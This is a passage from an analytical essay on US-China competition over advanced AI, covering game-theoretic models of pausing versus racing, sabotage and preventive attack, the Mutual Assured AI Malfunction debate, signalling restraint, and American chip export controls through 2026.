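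|---|---|---|
| Equal states, low uncertainty, loser gets nothing | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Same, but with twice the uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Same as the first, but the loser gets 0.3 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Leader with a 73% chance of winning | 0.4 | 4.3 |
| Laggard with a 27% chance of winning | 2.8 | 13.4 |

With two equal states, as in the first row, both race if C is below 1.6, which Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, which they call Trust, each state pauses only if it trusts the other to pause. Above 8.9, in Safe Harmony, both pause whatever they expect the other to do. In a fourth situation, Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. For example, a leader with a 95 per cent chance of winning would pause at any C, while its rival would race unless C was above about 3.9.

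Whether 1.6 is a high threshold depends on how bad it is to lose. When the loser gets nothing, a C of 1.6 means that the gap between losing and catastrophe is 1.6 times the gap between winning and losing. Many people would put human extinction much lower than that. But a government that thought foreign domination was nearly as bad as extinction would have a C close to zero, and would race.

The states in this model care only about their own payoffs. If they had a λ of 0.5, the threshold would rise from 1.6 to about 5.8, and with a λ of 0.9 to about 39. Fear of a common disaster can therefore support a moratorium between mildly positional states, but that fear has to be extremely strong if they care mostly about the gap.

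Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm from losing control of AI is rising. They cite warnings by leading researchers, a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans said AI posed risks to humanity, and government actions such as President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety. The evidence about governments is less convincing, because President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. When asked in September 2026 whether the industry should slow down, Trump said that the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way, according to Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would make America lose its edge over China, according to Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*.

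### When waiting does not make anyone safer

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds that the size of a shared catastrophe may not deter states from deploying AGI. In the model, two states are close to deployment, and if one waits, the other goes first. Suppose the prize is worth 100, deployment costs 10, and there is a 20 per cent chance of a disaster that costs each state 500. The state that deploys first can expect 80 − 100 − 10 = −30. The state that waits gets no prize but faces the same risk of disaster, so it can expect −100.

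If the disaster causes a loss of 5,000 instead, the figures are −930 and −1,000. Going first is still better by 70, because the expected loss from the disaster is the same for both states and cancels out. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of prizes for which a state deploys despite expecting a loss. This range grows as the potential disaster gets worse.

Roussel and colleagues reach a different result because a state in their model reduces the danger by pausing, whereas in Tan's model pausing only lets someone else take the same risk. Tan's assumption suits the last stage of a race between states that cannot stop each other, but is less suitable earlier, when a rival might also agree to wait.

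In Tan's model, states can only go first or second. If a state could instead stop its rival's system and leave its own switched off, it would get 0 rather than −30 or −100, before subtracting what it would lose from the attack and any retaliation. Because stopping both systems avoids the disaster, a greater danger can give a state more reason to sabotage its rival even when it gives the state no more reason to wait.

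Sharing the prize would also help. In this example, neither state would gain by going first if the second state were sure of about 44 per cent of the prize.

In the last extension of his model, Root finds that the shared, cumulative risks of misuse, misalignment and proliferation (the spread of dangerous AI to more countries or groups) could create conditions for cooperation. His earlier extensions all made competition worse.

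A small yearly risk can become a large one over time. A 2 per cent chance of disaster each year adds up to about 33 per cent over twenty years. If cooperation cut the yearly risk to 1 per cent, the total would be about 18 per cent. If a disaster meant a loss of 100 for each country, that reduction would spare each of them an expected loss of about 15 over twenty years but only 1 in the first year. A government that looks no further than the next election might not give up a lead for so small a benefit.

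Root expects this cooperation to support nonproliferation, which is probably the easiest goal to start with. If the United States and China both keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, neither falls behind. An agreement to limit their own best systems is harder, because one of them usually has more to give up.

### A world held back by threats of sabotage

States might also keep AI weak without agreeing to do so. In a scenario Barnett and Scher call Threat of Sabotage, countries hold back their own projects because they expect rivals to attack any that advance too far. This is stable only if each country can see what the others are doing and interfere before they can build something dangerous in secret. Security at AI projects would have to be good enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to spy on the projects.

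Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war in this scenario as high, the risk of losing control of AI as medium and the risk of misuse as low. One of their main concerns is that the arrangement may not stay stable. Rivals can probably see and sabotage today's leading projects, which need many thousands of advanced chips, but that could change. Barnett and Scher also object that even stable threats would address only rivalry, not the danger from AI itself. Even if the United States and China could promise not to seek a decisive advantage over each other, both might rush to build superintelligence for economic reasons and lose control of it.

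The two motives would lead states to behave differently if the threats stopped working. Suppose A moved its research to a site that B could not reach. A would now speed up if it had held back only because it feared an attack, but it would have no reason to if it had held back because it thought the technology was too dangerous.

Barnett and Scher would therefore like countries to move from threats to a verified halt. Monitoring could support both the threats and the halt. They compare it to the Treaty on Open Skies, which let countries fly over each other's territory to observe military activity. Countries could also dismantle data centres, so that anyone who broke the rules would need longer to build a dangerous system. Both steps would give a country more time to respond to a rival's project, whichever danger the country feared.

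### Why outsiders can hardly tell the motives apart

A state that fears a disaster may keep building AI if it trusts itself more than its rival. Suppose A thinks that only B's capability causes harm. If λ is zero, A will sabotage B when b/a is above 1/h, which is the basic condition with h in place of λ. If h is 0.5, A acts just as it would if it feared no disaster but had a λ of 0.5. In both cases it continues its own work and attacks when b/a is above 2.

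Tan calls this extra reason to go first the "saviour premium". It makes A race harder the more A fears the disaster. In the example where the disaster is worth −500, suppose A thinks its own system has a 20 per cent chance of causing it and B's has a 40 per cent chance. Waiting is now worth −200 to A instead of −100, so going first is better than waiting by 170 instead of 70.

What would reassure a state may reveal which danger it fears. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could credibly promise not to exploit a decisive advantage. It concludes that this would be difficult if adversaries were sure America would gain and use such an advantage, but that measures to show restraint could work well if adversaries were uncertain. A believable promise would calm a state that feared domination, but not one that feared an AI nobody could control. Proof that the AI reliably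 obeyed its owners would reassure a state worried about losing control, but it might alarm one worried about domination, because obedient AI makes a better weapon.

The terms for ending a halt can also reveal what a state wants. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that the parties would have to agree on both the limit and the reason for it. A state worried about safety would want to resume development once researchers had solved the safety problems, but one worried about its position might try to prolong the halt beyond that point, or to leave as soon as it could resume with a lead.

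Even a treaty against a common danger may need to allow for rivalry. Finke recommends that states give four months' notice before withdrawing, so that members can stay ahead if a country outside the treaty starts to catch up. Four months is roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre.

A government's explanation for acting against a rival's AI project is weak evidence of its motives, because it has reasons to misstate them. If it says the project endangers everyone, it may win support from countries that don't care which great power is ahead, but other governments will then ask why it isn't stopping its own project. Officials who do fear a disaster may prefer to talk about beating the rival, because admitting the danger would make their own programme harder to defend.

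A dispute in September 2026 shows how easily both sides can find support for their suspicions. Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay arguing that leading AI companies must slow down. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also asked Washington not to sell powerful chips or chip-making equipment to China. The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026) quotes his warning that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world". China's foreign ministry called this fearmongering. *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, attributed the American executives' calls for a slowdown to a wish to keep dominating the market.

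Amodei's offer to slow his own company is some evidence that he fears a common danger, but the chip ban would make sense under either motive. He also speaks for a company, not the American government. China's response is just as hard to interpret. The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) reports that Beijing rejected a pause on American terms while releasing its own updated framework for AI risks. China may take the danger seriously and still refuse a slowdown that would leave it in second place. If the American government offered to let Chinese inspectors into its data centres, it would be harder to accuse of merely protecting its lead, because inspections would put some of that lead at risk.

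## Retaliation, escalation and timing

A government with a high λ and an effective way to harm its rival may still leave the rival alone because it fears retaliation. In the condition for sabotage, b(λ − t) − r > a(1 − λs), r is the expected loss from retaliation for each unit of money spent on sabotage.

### What goes into r

Suppose B traces an act of sabotage to A with probability q. B then does damage worth R in return, and there is also a chance w of a war that would cost A an amount W. The expected cost is:

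r = q(R + wW)

Suppose λ is 0.5, a is 1 and b is 3, with no spillovers. Sabotage is then worth 1.5 − r and progress is worth 1, so A chooses sabotage if r is below 0.5. If q is 0.5 and R is 0.4, r is 0.2 and A sabotages. If being caught also brings a 1 per cent chance of a war that would lower A's payoff by 100, r rises to 0.7 and A chooses progress.

B may also blame A for something A did not do. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, argue that advanced AI could imitate another country's methods, which would make attacks hard to trace. Suppose B has a 30 per cent chance of blaming A even if A holds back. Sabotage then raises the chance of blame by only 20 percentage points, r falls to 0.28, and A goes ahead after all. Poor tracing therefore weakens deterrence both because a saboteur may escape blame and because a country that holds back may be blamed anyway.

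The chance of war depends partly on how B interprets the attack. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Because AI infrastructure is closely tied to the economy and the armed forces, B may also take an attack on it more seriously than A intended, as IAPS (the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy) notes. Rendall and colleagues warn that if sabotage is secret, a country might enter a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack had already compromised its systems. They also expect an AI race to leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis, and think some weaker states might let machines decide whether to launch nuclear weapons.

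R is smaller for a country that has little AI to lose. IAPS suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American projects, because it cannot otherwise compete.

A rival's ability to recover lowers b rather than raising r. The rival can rebuild a damaged data centre or move the work elsewhere, and it will probably protect its remaining sites better, so a second attack may achieve less than the first.

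### Why acting now can beat waiting

Fear of retaliation is a reason to hold back, but a state whose rival is growing stronger also has to consider what it could lose by waiting. In the example of the territory worth 100 that A and B share equally, a war would do 15 worth of damage to each. If each has an even chance of winning today, A can expect 50 − 15 = 35 from war. If A waits and B becomes stronger, A can still avoid war by giving B what B could expect to get by fighting.

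| B's later chance of winning | What war would then be worth to B | What A keeps if it waits | What A gets from war now | What A does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 45 | 50 | 35 | Waits |
| 75% | 60 | 40 | 35 | Waits |
| 90% | 75 | 25 | 35 | Attacks |

In the last row, B would like to promise A 40, which would leave B with 60, far more than the 35 it can expect from war today. But once B is strong enough to get 75 by fighting, it will have no reason to keep the promise, and A knows this. Political scientists call this a *commitment problem*. *Demonstrating Restraint* credits Powell (2006) with the standard account, which showed that a shift in power can lead to war even when neither side is hiding anything from the other. In this example, A attacks if B's chance of winning will rise by more than 30 percentage points, which matches the two sides' combined war costs of 30.

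AI could change the losses from a war as well as the chance of winning it. Suppose a war between A and B today could go nuclear, in which case each would lose 500, but B's future AI would let it fight without fear of nuclear retaliation and lose only 15. A then expects to keep 25 if it waits. Sabotage with a 60 per cent chance of preventing the shift would raise this to 40 on average, if it did not start a war. Because a nuclear war would leave A with −450, A should try sabotage only if the chance of starting such a war is below about 3 per cent.

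A would accept a much higher risk of nuclear war if it expected to lose its independence. If A stood to lose 250 from the shift instead of 25, it would accept a more than one-in-three chance of nuclear war for the same 60 per cent chance of preventing the shift.

### Burdette and Demelash's framework

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) applies this kind of reasoning to AGI. It lists four variables, which Clark (2025) quotes in *Import AI 430* from the version RAND published.

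The risk of preventive attack depends partly on how leaders expect power to shift. Attack is most likely if they believe that AGI will quickly bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and that these will last. A slow shift gives a state time to catch up, make alliances or build more weapons, so the danger is lower if AI spreads gradually through economies and armed forces, as Ding expects.

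A's choice also depends on how well the available preventive strategies would work. Delaying B by a year is valuable to A if A can use the year to catch up. If A will be just as far behind when the year ends, it will face the same choice again, and B will be angrier.

The costs of those strategies, including everything in r, also matter. Burdette and Demelash suggest spreading AI development among protected data centres with spare capacity, so that it does not depend on a few sites. An attacker would then have to strike more targets, which would make the attack more costly and harder to limit.

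The last variable is whether leaders regard conflict with the rival as inevitable. Conflict here includes a stronger rival making excessive demands without fighting. In the last row of the table, A keeps 25 if B exploits its strength and 50 if it does not. A therefore prefers a war worth 35 only if it thinks the chance of exploitation is above 60 per cent. Britain and France can each watch the other develop military AI without considering an attack, because the chance of exploitation is close to zero.

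Burdette and Demelash examine three scenarios in which these pressures might lead to preventive war. They conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but more likely to come from an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than from an attempt to prevent one.

This may seem odd, since the country without AGI has more to fear, but the four variables may explain it. A country that already has AGI knows what the technology can do and what it would lose by sharing it. It may also have new weapons that make an attack more effective and retaliation less damaging. A country trying to prevent a monopoly has to act on a forecast, against a rival whose forces are intact, and it may still hope to copy or steal the technology.

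*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), divides the US-China rivalry into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is about to get it, only one has it, and both have it. An attack to prevent a monopoly would come in the second phase, and an attack to preserve one in the third. CNAS recommends that American policymakers rehearse how and when they might block a Chinese AGI project, so American analysts are considering preventive action as well as worrying about being its target. CNAS warns that the phases could blur together if nobody can tell when AGI has arrived.

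The finding that war is unlikely comes from reasoning about scenarios, since there are no past AGI races to count. It also concerns military action. A secret cyberattack that slows a laboratory for a few weeks has a much lower r than a missile strike, so it could be fairly likely even if war is not.

Clark sees a dilemma for people who advise governments. Leaders who understand how powerful AI might become can prepare for it, but they are also the most likely to consider a preventive attack.

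### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace by deterring states from aggressive bids for sole dominance in AI. Under what they call *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, any state that made such a bid could expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The attacks would start with covert interference and become more severe if the project continued, up to physical attacks on data centres.

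The name MAIM is modelled on mutual assured destruction, in which neither of two nuclear powers attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. However, nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of punishment after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on the threat of stopping a project before it succeeds. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, describes the aim as preventing destabilising projects for some years, until states can move to a more stable system with verification.

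Hendrycks and colleagues present MAIM both as a description of how states will behave and as a policy they should adopt. Oscar Delaney of IAPS breaks the description into three claims, taking the United States as the leader:

| Claim | Delaney's probability |
|---|---|
| China expects an American monopoly on superintelligence to leave it almost powerless | 70% |
| If so, China carries out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months | 60% |
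| If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

Together these give a probability of about 25 per cent. The figures are one analyst's judgement, but they show that someone can find each step more likely than not and still doubt the conclusion. The most dangerous outcome, in which the first two claims are true and the third is false, has a probability of about 17 per cent on Delaney's figures.

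### Where to draw the line

AI improves gradually, without an event as unmistakable as a nuclear explosion. Wildeford and Delaney argue that a country could keep taking steps that are each too small to justify an attack. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects superintelligence to emerge from a thousand such steps, and unevenly across fields, so there would be no obvious moment to strike.

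Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a usable line is the point at which many AIs conduct AI research without human help. They also argue that a threat can work without a precise line. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody has said exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid.

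That comparison is only partly reassuring. A government whose cities lose power knows that something extraordinary has happened, but the step from AI that does most of a laboratory's research to AI that does all of it might look like an ordinary month's progress. METR's finding that AI has already sped up Anthropic's work shows that a country can get well into this process without crossing Hendrycks and Khoja's line.

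The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that fully automated research is also the latest possible point to draw a line, since superintelligence might follow quickly. It favors limits on making advanced chips or on how much computing power a country gathers in one place. Those are easier to observe, but they would also restrict a lot of harmless AI.

### What a rival can see

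*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) made some of the earliest criticisms of MAIM. Restating them, Mazarr says that intelligence about a rival's AI would hardly be reliable enough to justify starting a war, and that each side would watch the other with near paranoia. The paper called this a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Even good intelligence can produce mostly false alarms if dangerous projects are rare. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival's project is dangerous. A spy agency recognises a dangerous project 90 per cent of the time and mistakes a harmless one for a dangerous one 10 per cent of the time. When the agency raises the alarm, the chance that the project is dangerous is only about 32 per cent.

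Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility raises the risk of conflict, but say that this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. Their plan includes inspections and talks that would let each side see more. They add that security at most AI laboratories is lax, so capable spies can already learn a great deal. Delaney agrees that China can probably follow technical work inside American projects, but thinks China will have more trouble predicting what an unprecedented technology will do.

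MIRI considers the argument for inspections circular. A state is supposed to obtain them by threatening to sabotage dangerous projects, but it may not know which projects to threaten until it has inspectors. It could threaten other assets instead, but that would look much more like blackmail. States might still agree to inspections if both wanted them for their own protection, in which case the agreement would depend less on the threat.

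### Whether the threat is believable

MAIM also requires a state to be able and willing to carry out its threat. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add that the victim can deter the saboteur. If the United States threatened severe retaliation, China might rather risk American domination than nuclear war.

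Hendrycks and Khoja reply that leading AI projects are exposed because they need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres that are hard to put underground, and because their supply chains are fragile. They also argue that ideas about what is acceptable can change, and give the example of mutual assured destruction, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. They say MAIM doesn't depend on the victim knowing who attacked it, because the project stops either way.

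This last reply is correct for a single act of sabotage but weakens another part of the plan. The early, milder attacks are supposed to warn a rival that worse will follow unless it stops. An anonymous attack can't give that warning, because the victim doesn't know who wants it to stop or whether the failure was an accident.

MIRI's main doubt is whether sabotage would do more than delay a project. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they may notice interference and return to an earlier version. In tabletop exercises, where people play governments and companies, American and Chinese teams have often sabotaged each other. MIRI reports that this slowed both sides' projects without halting either, though it admits the sample is small.

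The more valuable the prize, the more reliable sabotage has to be to deter a state from pursuing it. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to a state and the project costs 10. If the only danger is losing the project, the state will go ahead unless sabotage has at least a 90 per cent chance of stopping it. If the rival also does other damage worth 50 whenever it stops the project, a 60 per cent chance is enough to deter the state. MIRI therefore expects that the threat will have to include broader punishment, which makes a war more likely.

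Rehman and colleagues similarly argue, against Hendrycks, that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having rivals destroy it, so it may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat of sabotage is useful even against a determined state, because it could push that state towards less risky methods and force it to spend money on protection. They also think that a state which protected its project and refused to negotiate would reveal its hostile intentions. But a peaceful state that feared sabotage would protect its data centres too, so protection alone reveals little about a state's intentions.

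### Sprinting before the attack comes

A state that fears sabotage may try to build superintelligence before its rivals act. Mazarr points out that if superintelligence would let its owner block an attack, building it fast enough would remove the threat. Whether a state can do this depends on how long the last stage takes. If fully automated research takes twelve months to produce superintelligence, and a rival takes three months to notice and two to decide, the rival has seven months left to act. If the research takes only four months, the state has superintelligence before the rival has decided what to do.

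David Abecassis thinks this stage might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years. Delaney notes that a slower stage gives China time to respond, but if it is slow enough, China may be able to keep up, and then there is no monopoly to prevent.

A rival that expects a sprint has a reason to attack earlier, when its evidence is weaker. In the example of the spy agency, the rival might have to act on an alarm that is wrong two times out of three. Inspections only partly solve this problem. Tan finds that verification slows the race during development but adds instability in the final "breakout" stage, when a state rushes to deploy AGI.

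### Whether to protect data centres

Critics and defenders of MAIM give opposite advice about protecting AI projects. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening them in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. Delaney lists measures for those who agree, such as building data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and forgoing the highest level of cybersecurity.

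Mazarr thinks this reverses the lesson of the Cold War. Nuclear deterrence was stable because each side's weapons could survive an attack, so neither gained by striking first. He proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI, while spreading out and protecting the systems they depend on. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience, along with ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. The strategy doesn't aim to win the race or slow it down.

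Protection makes sabotage less attractive. In the earlier example where the shift would cost A 25, if protection cuts the chance of successful sabotage from 60 to 20 per cent, the highest chance of nuclear war that A would accept falls from about 3 to 1 per cent. But it also makes it easier for B to bid for dominance. Which effect matters more depends on whether a sudden, lasting monopoly is possible. Mazarr thinks it is unlikely, in which case resilience is clearly the better policy. Someone who agrees with Hendrycks and Khoja that automated research could leave rivals far behind has more reason to want every project to remain vulnerable.

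Protection also takes time to build. If A sees that B's data centres will be out of reach in two years, it has a reason to attack before then, much like a state whose rival is growing stronger. B could try to avoid this by protecting its sites gradually or offering inspections during the work.

### How a leader could signal restraint

A leader might instead try to remove its rivals' reason to attack by convincing them that it will not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. *Demonstrating Restraint* calls such a use "trampling" and treats the United States as the leader. In its scenario, the United States first decides what signal to send. The adversary sees the signal but not America's intentions, and decides whether to attack. If it does not attack, the United States may gain a decisive advantage and must then choose whether to use it.

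Suppose that China would lose 100 if the United States trampled it, and 20 if it launched a preventive attack that was certain to work. China attacks if it thinks the chance of trampling is above 20 per cent. Trampling requires that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is going to get one, and that it wants to use it. If China gives these probabilities of 60, 60 and 50 per cent, the chance of trampling is 18 per cent, and China holds back without any signal. If China is sure of the first two, the chance is 50 per cent, and a signal has to reduce its estimate of the third from 50 to 20 per cent to prevent an attack.

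A gesture that requires a large sacrifice may not achieve this. Suppose that avoiding an attack is worth 40 to the United States, and that trampling China would be worth another 100 to an aggressive American government but nothing to a restrained one. A restrained government would give up as much as 40 to send a reassuring signal. An aggressive one would give up as much as 140, because the signal would also give it time to become dominant. China therefore learns nothing from seeing the United States give up 30.

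A promise that carries a penalty for breaking it can work better, because the penalty changes what an aggressive government would want to do later. But if trampling is worth 100 to that government, a penalty of 30 won't stop it, and the penalty has to be above 100. *Demonstrating Restraint* doubts that ordinary reputational damage would be enough. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States gained from it. Other countries usually punish broken promises in later dealings, but a dominant United States might have little to fear from that.

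Governments also change. A restrained government may lose office to an aggressive one, and even officials who sincerely intend restraint may change their minds once they have far more power than anyone before them. If China is 90 per cent sure that the present American government is restrained, but sees a 30 per cent chance that a restrained government will change in one of these ways, the chance of facing an aggressive government is 37 per cent. That is enough for China to attack if it is certain America will gain a decisive advantage.

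*Demonstrating Restraint* therefore also considers "foreclosure guarantees", which would make trampling very difficult or impossible. In one that Delaney describes, the United States would write into its AI's basic instructions that it must not help overthrow foreign governments and must block attempts to build an AI without that rule. China would have to be able to check that the rule was present and worked. Delaney doubts that the United States would agree to such a strict limit.

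A guarantee need not last forever if the adversary expects to catch up, but it may have to cover companies as well as the government. *Demonstrating Restraint* cites research showing that Chinese military researchers saw the abilities of Google DeepMind, whose AlphaGo program beat the best human Go players, as an extension of American state power. An American president's promise might not reassure them if they thought a private laboratory could build the weapon anyway.

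## What governments have done to slow rivals

Governments have set back rivals' technology by methods ranging from refusing sales to wrecking equipment. How much a government gives up to do this is some guide to its positional weight (λ).

When A refuses to sell B a chip, A loses its profit from the sale, g, and B loses v, the chip's value to B minus its price. If B doesn't retaliate, refusing makes sense for A when λ is above g/v. If A would have gained 1 and B 4, λ has to be above 0.25. But if B can buy a chip almost as good elsewhere, v might be only 1.25, and λ would have to be above 0.8.

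### Fighters, satellites and televisions

In *Do Relative Gains Matter?* (1991), the political scientist Michael Mastanduno compared three American responses to Japanese industrial policy. At the time, the Soviet threat was fading and Japanese companies were catching up with or overtaking American ones. On Grieco's account, the alliance with Japan should have kept America's sensitivity to relative gains (k) low, but America's relative decline should have raised it.

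The Pentagon urged Japan to develop its FSX fighter jointly with the United States by modifying an American aircraft, instead of building its own. According to RAND's *Conflicting U.S. Objectives in Weapon System Codevelopment*, the Pentagon wanted the two countries' forces to be able to operate together and to prevent the growth of an independent Japanese arms industry. Japan agreed to work on a version of the F-16, but when the agreement reached Congress in early 1989, critics objected that the technology would help Japanese industry compete with America's. The Bush administration reopened the deal, secured about 40 per cent of the production work for American firms and limited the software that Japan would receive.

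Both sides of this argument could have been thinking about relative gains. Suppose that selling Japan finished F-16s was worth 5 to the United States and 2 to Japan, joint development 3 and 5, and a purely Japanese fighter 0 and 4. With λ at 0.5, the United States would value these options at 4, 0.5 and −2. Joint development was then a bad deal for the United States if Japan would otherwise have bought F-16s, and a good one if Japan would otherwise have built its own fighter. Lieshout criticised Grieco for leaving out what happens without a deal.

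The United States lost some goodwill and little money by reopening the agreement, so even a low λ could justify the decision. The decision left Japanese engineers without the American flight-control software, so they had to write their own, which was expensive but taught them how to do it.

In the satellite case, the United States threatened trade sanctions to make Japan open its government purchases to foreign companies. Japan agreed in 1990 to let them bid for satellites other than those meant for research. Japanese manufacturers lost a protected market in which they could have learned to compete. But American manufacturers also gained orders, so a government with a λ of zero might have done the same.

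Japan was also ahead in high-definition television, and American electronics firms asked their government for $1.35 billion in support to catch up. White House officials who opposed industrial policy blocked the support. Mastanduno found that officials worried about relative gains in all three cases, but that this worry shaped policy only on the fighter and the satellites. He attributed much of the difference to the beliefs of the officials in charge and the agencies they worked for.

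The refusal to subsidise television does not prove that λ was low, because a government that badly wanted to beat Japan might still have doubted that its money would help. Beltz, a researcher at the American Enterprise Institute, used the case to argue that governments plan commercial technology poorly, because success depends on factors such as consumers' taste for products that don't exist yet. American firms later developed a digital system that overtook Japan's analogue one.

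### Cold War export controls

The United States treated the Soviet Union much more harshly than it treated Japan. In 1949, the United States and its allies set up a committee, CoCom, to coordinate limits on their sales to the Soviet bloc. The committee lasted until 1994.

The allies disagreed about how much to withhold. Western European countries had more trade with the bloc to lose than the United States did, and in 1954 they got a shorter list of restricted goods. They may have feared the Soviet army, which all the allies faced, just as much as the United States did. But their g was larger, so the same λ justified fewer restrictions.

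### "As large of a lead as possible"

In September 2022, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, announced a more ambitious aim for American export controls. He said the United States had previously used a "sliding scale", under which it needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead, but now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips (Sullivan 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*).

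Sullivan described this as rethinking the pursuit of "relative" advantages, but both the old and new aims are relative in the sense used in the debate over gains. Under the sliding scale, widening the lead beyond a couple of generations is worth nothing. This is like Powell's model, in which a gap can be harmless until it is large enough to win a war. Under the new aim, any increase in the lead matters, as every unit of the gap does in Grieco's formula.

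For example, under a sliding scale of two generations, China can buy the eighth generation of chips when American firms are making their tenth, and the eleventh when they reach the thirteenth. If the limit stays at the eighth, the gap grows from two generations to five by then, unless China learns to make better chips itself.

The US export controls of October 2022 set fixed limits on China's access to chip technology. They stopped sales of the best AI chips to China and restricted the machines, software and expertise for making advanced chips there. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, had warned that about $400 million of sales in one quarter were at risk. Lam Research, which makes chip-making machines, expected to lose $2 billion to $2.5 billion of sales in 2023.

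Until the United States tightened its export controls in October 2023, Chinese firms could still buy slightly weaker chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with them. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a shortage of money. If the chips were worth several times as much to China as the sales were to the United States, a λ of 0.2 or 0.3 was enough to justify the controls, where λ is the weight the United States gives to China's loss relative to its own.

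Sullivan also said that controls could be used to "impose costs on adversaries" as well as for prevention. He said the restrictions on Russia after it invaded Ukraine had forced it to use chips from dishwashers in military equipment. That is a wish to make a rival worse off, although Russia, unlike China, was fighting a war at the time.

### Chip sales in 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration has changed direction several times. In April 2025 it halted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to meet the American limits, and three months later it allowed them again, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (2025). The halt led Nvidia to take a $4.5 billion charge in one quarter, mainly for chips and materials it could no longer use. China lost access to a chip that was weaker than Nvidia's best and that Chinese companies could partly replace, so a government would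 need a higher λ to justify the halt than to justify the 2022 controls.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the reversal to a deal over magnets made from rare earths, a group of metals that China dominates. Such a reversal can happen without a change in λ. Suppose λ is 0.5 and a sale is worth 1 to the United States and 3 to China. The United States gives up 1 by refusing but denies China 3, which it values at 1.5, so it refuses. If China then retaliates by withholding magnets worth 1 to American industry, the United States gives up 2 by refusing, so it sells.

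In January 2026 the United States eased its policy on selling China the H200, a much more powerful chip, and began to review applications one by one. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Washington approved ten Chinese buyers and put a 25 per cent tariff on the chips, which pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan to China. The tariff transfers money from Nvidia to the government, so it increases America's total gain only if Chinese buyers pay a higher price. The United States still bans sales of its most advanced chips to China. Selling China an older generation looks more like the sliding scale than Sullivan's policy.

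Officials have disagreed about how far to go. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs American export controls, pressed staff to speed up approvals of Nvidia H200 chip exports to China, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. The administration then restricted Chinese companies' remote use of American chips in other countries in November 2026. Kessler's agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), issued the rule but said it was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council (BIS, 2026).

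The new rule requires a licence to use advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies based in China, wherever the data centres are. It also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for many American-owned buyers, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. American chip sellers will lose some business, but American cloud companies may pick up customers from their foreign competitors, which would reduce the cost to the United States. Chinese firms lose computing power they had been renting, though they lose less if they can find another supplier or hide who they are.

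The United States suspects Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. President Trump suggested that Lutnick may have delayed an earlier restriction on sales to the company to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

### China's own restrictions

Although the United States had approved exports of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that only a "very small quantity" had reached the mainland and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). This was in large part because China's government had limited imports.

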